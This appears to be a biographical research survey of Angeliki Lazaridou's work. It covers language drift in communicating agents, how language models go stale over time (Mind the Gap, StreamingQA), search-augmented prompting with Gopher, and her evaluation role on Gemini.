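Agents that learn to communicate from scratch have no incentive to use English. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, therefore started with a model that could already write it. The agent would learn how to say things from data and what to say from the reward in a referential game. The difficulty is language drift, in which training for task success moves an agent's messages away from ordinary human language.

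The team used 10,000 cartoon scenes of two children, Mike and Jenny, with about six human-written captions each. A captioning model learned to describe a scene without using the other picture in the game, so it might produce "Mike is smiling" even when Mike was smiling in both pictures.

One way to add the reward is to fine-tune the captioning model on it. Another is to train on captions and the game at the same time. Both change the model that holds the agent's knowledge of English. The team's new method, reranking, leaves that model frozen. The model proposes 20 captions, and a separate component learns from the reward which to send. The most successful version, the "noisy channel" reranker, scores each caption s as follows:

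score(s) = p(target | s, both pictures) × p(s | target picture)

The first factor estimates how likely a listener is to choose the target after reading the caption. The second is the probability the captioning model assigns to the caption. If "Mike is smiling" has a probability of 0.6 but fits both pictures, a listener would be right half the time, so its score is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. "Mike has a yellow hat" has a probability of only 0.4, but a listener would be right 90% of the time, so it scores 0.36 and is chosen.

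The table gives the percentage of correct choices on difficult pairs of pictures, by the listener that trained alongside each speaker and by people.

| Speaker | Trained listener | People |
|---|---|---|
| Code developed from nothing | 98 | 50 |
| Captioning only | 77 | 78 |
| Fine-tuning on reward | 82 | 62 |
| Fine-tuning, with a penalty for leaving the original model | 79 | 69 |
| Captions and game together | 94 | 71 |
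| Noisy channel reranking | 83 | 86 |

The code developed from scratch worked best between machines, but people could only guess at its meaning. Fine-tuning and joint training made the speaker harder for people to understand than plain captioning did. Only reranking improved on plain captioning, and its noisy channel version came close to the 87% that people achieved with human-written captions chosen to distinguish the pictures. Reranking depends on having a suitable caption among the 20, and Lazaridou and colleagues warned that a general language model such as GPT-2 might not supply one.

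They distinguished three kinds of drift. Structural drift is a loss of grammar and fluency. One fine-tuned speaker produced "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the word. Semantic drift occurs when words stop matching the picture, as when a speaker used "tree" for the ground. A language model can detect structural drift and an image-captioning model can detect semantic drift, because each assigns low probabilities to messages that have drifted in that way.

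Pragmatic drift is harder to detect, because the message is fluent and true but the listener interprets it differently than a person would. In one game, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat" even though Mike had a hat in both pictures. People had to guess which picture the speaker meant, but the trained listener chose correctly. The two agents had apparently settled on a private meaning, such as "Mike has a yellow hat".

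To isolate this effect, the team restricted a speaker to human-written captions of the target, which ruled out bad grammar and false descriptions. When only the reranker learned from the reward, the trained listener scored 88% and people scored 92%. When both agents' image-processing networks could change as well, the listener rose to 96% and people fell to 88%. The agents could therefore develop a private code even when they used correct English. Training the speaker with a fixed listener that had learned from human captions partly remedied the problem. This helped the fine-tuned speaker most, raising its score with people from 69% to 75%.

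### Agents that both speak and listen

Recent work has returned to the problem of partners that adapt only to each other. In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) placed two agents on a five-by-five grid with two items. Each agent could see the value of only one item, and both had to pick up the more valuable one at the same time. At every step, each agent could send one of four symbols.

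Trained pairs succeeded 98.7% of the time, but an agent paired with a copy of itself succeeded only 6.5% of the time, because each agent had learned to understand its partner's code but not its own. Training in a group of three raised the rate with a copy to 94.4%, and letting the agents in a pair also practise with copies of themselves raised it to 96.8%. Adding a third agent therefore made a large difference, although Chaabouni and colleagues had gained little from much larger populations. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues' agents both sent and received messages, so a shared code saved them from learning a different one for each partner.

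Imitation, which Chaabouni and colleagues had tried among senders, also helps agents converge. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents both sent and received messages about photographs of faces. A moderate amount of imitation raised the score for shared conventions from 68% to 83%, while success in the game fell only from 98.6% to 97.4%. With the strongest imitation, the convention score reached 87%, but success fell to 89%.

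## Language models that go out of date, and the work on Gemini

Every language model is trained on text that ends on a certain date. A model trained on newspapers up to September 2017, for example, has little basis for predicting the name "Ardern" after "New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda", because Jacinda Ardern took office that October. From 2021, alongside her work on agents, Lazaridou studied what happens to a model as its training text goes out of date.

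*Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) measured how much it matters that language models go out of date. Lazaridou shares equal credit with Adhiguna Kuncoro and Elena Gribovskaya, and the eleven other authors include Kris Cao, her co-author on negotiating agents. The paper uses the term "temporal generalization" for a model's ability to handle text written after its training data ends.

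The usual way of testing models hid the problem. Researchers collected text from the web and split it at random into training and test sets, so a model tested on an article from May 2018 had probably trained on other articles from that month. The answers to published benchmarks might also already be in the training text. One of the paper's examples is LAMBADA, the last-word test that Lazaridou had helped to build. It came out in 2016, and GPT-3 trained on web text gathered between 2016 and 2019. This overlap makes GPT-3's high score on LAMBADA harder to interpret, though it doesn't prove that the model trained on the test's passages, and OpenAI had tried to filter out such material.

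### An old model and a fresh one

For the main experiment, the team took 24,000 test documents from 2018 and 2019, 1,000 for each month. They then trained two copies of the same network. The stale model's training text ended in September 2017. For the control model, the team worked backwards from the end of 2019, leaving out the test documents, until they had as much text as they had used for the stale model. Any difference in score therefore comes from the dates of the text, not its quantity.

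The score is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | earlier words))

Lower perplexity is better. If a model gives one word a probability of 1/4 and the next a probability of 1/100, its perplexity over the two words is √(4 × 100) = 20, the same as if it had chosen each word from 20 equally likely ones.

| Test text | Control model | Stale model | Increase | Control's training text from 2018–2019 |
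|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| A larger news collection | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% | 34.8% |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% | 14.5% |

On the first news collection, the stale model was about 6% worse ((22.45 − 21.11) / 21.11). The gap was much bigger on the larger collection, at 16%, partly because the number of articles in it had grown so fast that over a third of the control model's text came from the test period (last column). The 16% therefore depends on how much fresh text the control model had, as well as on how quickly news changes. A German version of the experiment gave a gap of 15%.

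The team also wanted to know whether a model gets steadily worse as it ages. Raw perplexity isn't enough to show this, because some months have harder documents. Suppose the stale model scores 22 in January and 24 in December. The rise might only mean that December's articles were longer. But if the control model scores 21 and 22 on the same articles, the stale model's disadvantage has grown from 5% to 9%, and that growth is due to age. This relative gap widened over the two years on all three collections. It also widened in tests on earlier years, and it kept growing when the team used training text that ended as early as 2012.

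### Which words suffer

Common nouns accounted for most of the overall decline in performance because there are so many of them, but performance fell fastest on proper nouns and numbers. The stale model did badly on people whose place in the news had changed, such as Bolsonaro, Pompeo and Khashoggi, and on terms such as "MeToo". Its predictions worsened faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle.

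To study the worst cases, Lazaridou and colleagues picked out 287 "emerging new words". Each occurred at least 50 times in the test documents and was either absent from the training text or at least five times rarer there. One was "Novichok", the nerve agent used against Sergei and Yulia Skripal in 2018. The stale model's perplexity on these words was 110, compared with 22 overall.

Perplexity depended heavily on whether the word had already appeared in the same document. It fell from 695 at the first mention to 76 at the second if the first was still within the text the network could look back over, because attention makes it easy to copy a word from there. If the first mention was out of range, perplexity at the second was over 2,700. A model can thus handle some news it never trained on, as long as that news appears in the text it can look back over.

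### Why size did not help

In 2021 the standard way to improve a language model was to make it larger, so the team trained a stale model with 448 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) instead of 287 million. The larger model's perplexity was 5.5% lower, but its performance declined over time at about the same rate. On text from late 2019, the smaller control model performed better because it had been trained on more recent text.

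The test was modest, since it compared only two model sizes, both far smaller than GPT-3 with its 175 billion parameters, and finding no significant difference between two slopes doesn't show that they are equal. Still, adding parameters can't supply the name of a minister who took office after the training text ended.

The team confirmed this with 438 questions about who held a given government post in a given month. Accuracy on questions about 2019 fell substantially as the training cutoff moved back towards 2012. But on 10,000 questions about news articles from 2009, which the models could read before answering, a model trained on text up to the end of 2008 did exactly as well as one trained on text up to the end of 2009, because both could copy the answer from the article.

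### Updating a model as the news arrives

The obvious cure is to retrain the model from scratch at intervals, but that is expensive, and the model still ages in between. The team tried dynamic evaluation, which makes small training steps on each new document as it arrives:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α∇ℓ(Dₜ; θₜ)

Here θₜ stands for the model's parameters when document Dₜ arrives, and ℓ is the loss, which is high when the model gives the document a low probability. The gradient ∇ℓ shows how the loss changes with each parameter, and α sets the step size. The model is scored on how well it predicts each document before it trains on that document.

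On the first news collection, updating the model lowered perplexity only from 22.45 to 22.17 overall, but from 110 to 66 on emerging new words. On scientific abstracts, the updated model reached 20.98, and it needed only about a week of new abstracts to overtake the control model. When the team updated only the network's bias terms, fewer than one in a thousand of its parameters, the model did as well on news as with a full update.

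As the model adapted to new text, it became worse at predicting old text, a problem called "catastrophic forgetting". It also still went out of date on both news collections, though more slowly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggested that a model might instead keep new knowledge in an external store, which people can update without changing the model's parameters. Two papers in 2022 took up that idea.

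### Questions with dates

Perplexity only indirectly measures whether a model gives a correct answer, which is often what users want. *StreamingQA* (Liška, Kočiský and colleagues, 2022) introduced a large set of questions to test how well models keep up with new information. Tomáš Kočiský and Gribovskaya led the project, and Lazaridou is the last of the fourteen authors.

The answers come from about 11 million news articles published between 2007 and 2020. Each question is dated to when someone might have asked it, and each article to when it was published. One question, dated 30 May 2020, is what Donald Trump called his plan to speed up a COVID-19 vaccine. The answer, "Operation Warp Speed", comes from an article published eleven days earlier. About half the test questions cover the month before the question date and test whether a model has learned recent news. The rest go back as far as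 2007 and test whether it has forgotten older facts.

People wrote 8,758 of the test questions, and a large language model generated another 27,620 from the articles. The team kept a question only if three annotators agreed that it was factual, grammatical and unambiguous.

The team first tested "closed-book" models, which answer from their parameters alone. They trained one on data up to the end of 2019 and another from scratch on data up to the end of 2020. The third was a copy of the first that they updated month by month with new articles. Each monthly update took 10,000 training steps, compared with 200,000 for a full retraining.

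The monthly updates improved answers about recent events and did little harm to older knowledge. After many updates, the model was about 5% behind the fully retrained one on questions about the past. This forgetting was much milder than in *Mind the Gap*, but the two studies are hard to compare because *Mind the Gap* measured perplexity after continual small updates, not answers to questions after monthly ones. Full retraining was still the most accurate option overall.

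In "open-book" models, a retriever finds passages in the collection of articles, and a language model, the generator, uses them to write the answer. Adding the 2020 articles to the collection produced most of the possible improvement at once, without any training and with almost no forgetting. But a generator with up-to-date parameters still did better than an outdated one given the same passages.

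Liška and colleagues traced this to how often a name appears in the news. A closed-book model did about 10 percentage points better on questions with very common names, which appeared many times in its training data, so updating its parameters helped most with those names. Search helped most with obscure names, because a common name matches thousands of articles and the retriever has more trouble finding the right one.

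Dates also helped the retriever. For recent questions, the article it found was typically 41 days away from the right one when it could use dates, and 1,101 days away when it could not. Relative time expressions such as "13 years ago" remained difficult. One of the best systems scored 0.36 out of 1 on generated questions that contained them, compared with 0.71 on those with no time expression, which concern the latest news.

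### Web search in the prompt

The open-book models in *StreamingQA* needed special training to use what they retrieved. That same year, Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2022) described a simpler method in *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering*. The method put search results into the model's prompt, the text that the model continues, without changing the model's parameters.

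The system sends the user's question to Google Search word for word and takes the top 20 pages. These average about 2,000 words, too long for the models of the time, so the system splits them into six-sentence paragraphs. It represents the question and each paragraph as vectors of word counts, with rare words weighted more heavily, and ranks the paragraphs by cosine similarity to the question. This is close to the oldest technique of distributional semantics, which Lazaridou had learned in Trento.

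The prompt begins with 15 worked examples, each with a piece of evidence, a question and an answer. One of the retrieved paragraphs and the new question follow, and the model continues the pattern by writing an answer. It does this four times for each of the 50 best paragraphs, which gives 200 candidate answers.

The last step is to choose among them. The model's own probability for an answer is an unreliable guide, since it may favour any phrase that stands out in the paragraph. Lazaridou and her co-authors therefore also used a noisy-channel score, a relative of the one she had used in 2020 to choose captions. For an answer a, a question q and a piece of evidence e, it is

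score(a) = p(q | a, e) × p(a | e) / p(q | e)

The first factor is how probable the question would be, given the answer. Suppose a paragraph mentions that the second season of *Breaking Bad* began in 2009 and had 13 episodes. Both numbers could answer a question about the show, but a question about when the season began is more probable given "2009" than given "13". The best results came from combining several such probabilities.

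The experiments used Gopher, DeepMind's model with 280 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with 200 candidates in each generation test. In the last column, the model received the right evidence from the dataset instead of search results.

| Test | No search | Search | Search with combined scores | Right evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-fact questions (NQ) | 25.8 | 32.7 | 38.4 | 61.7 |
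| Questions needing several facts (HotpotQA) | 21.2 | 26.3 | 30.3 | 54.8 |
| Checking claims (FEVER) | 44.5 | 52.0 | 57.2 | 66.6 |
| Yes-or-no reasoning (StrategyQA) | 61.0 | 64.6 | 66.2 | 80.4 |

Search helped on every test, but specialized systems still did better on all but the last. On the single-fact questions, the 50 paragraphs contained the right answer 85% of the time, so the main difficulty was picking it out. The search failed more often on questions that needed several facts. A question about how an Ethiopian woman's mother was related to an emperor, for example, calls for more than one search, but the system made only one.

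With just five paragraphs found by searching, a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, beat Gopher without search on the single-fact questions. Lazaridou and colleagues concluded that it might be better to slow down "the race towards the biggest model" and find better ways to use existing models, including more computation when answering. Researchers kept building larger models, but extra computation at that stage later became a major source of progress, mainly through models that write out long chains of reasoning.

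Gopher's training text ended in November 2020, and the most direct test of staleness was a small set of 80 questions about 2021 and later. Search raised the share of correct answers from 15.8% to 22.4%, a gain of about five questions. This was still below the system's 28.1% on the full set of questions. The researchers suspected that facts stored in the model's parameters were interfering with newer ones in the search results.

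These figures describe models from 2021 and 2022 and don't indicate how well current models handle recent events. Web search has since become a standard feature of commercial chatbots, so their answers can use information beyond their training data.

Lazaridou and her three co-authors also expected open access to the web to cause problems with misinformation and harmful content. They had relied on the search engine's safeguards and called for more work on understanding and reducing the risks, though they thought the benefits were greater if researchers proceeded responsibly. *Mind the Gap* had noted that a model trained before 2020 might describe movements such as Black Lives Matter in dated or biased language, and that a model that keeps learning might pick up new prejudices. Both passages are joint statements about particular methods, so they do not establish Lazaridou's personal position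 on the wider risks of AI.

### Gopher and Gemini

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and Gribovskaya also co-wrote the 2021 paper that introduced Gopher. It has 80 authors, so it is hard to tell from the author list what each person did.

Google credited Lazaridou as co-lead for evaluation, with Orhan Firat, on the first Gemini models in 2023. She was one of some thirty project leads, who were in charge of areas such as text, data and infrastructure. Safety had its own lead, and other people led evaluation for the Gemini chatbot, so her credit is for testing the underlying models. The credit does not show which tests she designed or ran. Several of her earlier collaborators were core contributors, including Gribovskaya, Kočiský, Cao and Rahma Chaabouni, the first author of the 2022 study of large populations of agents.

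The work suited Lazaridou, who had spent years designing tests. Test material can leak into a model's training data, which was a familiar problem. Google searched Gemini's training data for such leaks, found some minor issues, and decided not to report a score on LAMBADA.

Lazaridou is the eighth author of the 2024 paper on Gemini 1.5, according to the publication list on a page that Mila, the Quebec AI institute, keeps for one of its alumni, Kartikeya Badola. Most of the names next to hers are those of other leads from the first Gemini project, which suggests that she still had a senior part in the work, although the list doesn't give roles. The paper's title refers to understanding "across millions of tokens of context", a token being a word or a piece of one. The network in *Mind the Gap* had a memory of 1,600 tokens. Her work on Gemini is documented only up to the 2024 paper, so her present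 post is unconfirmed.
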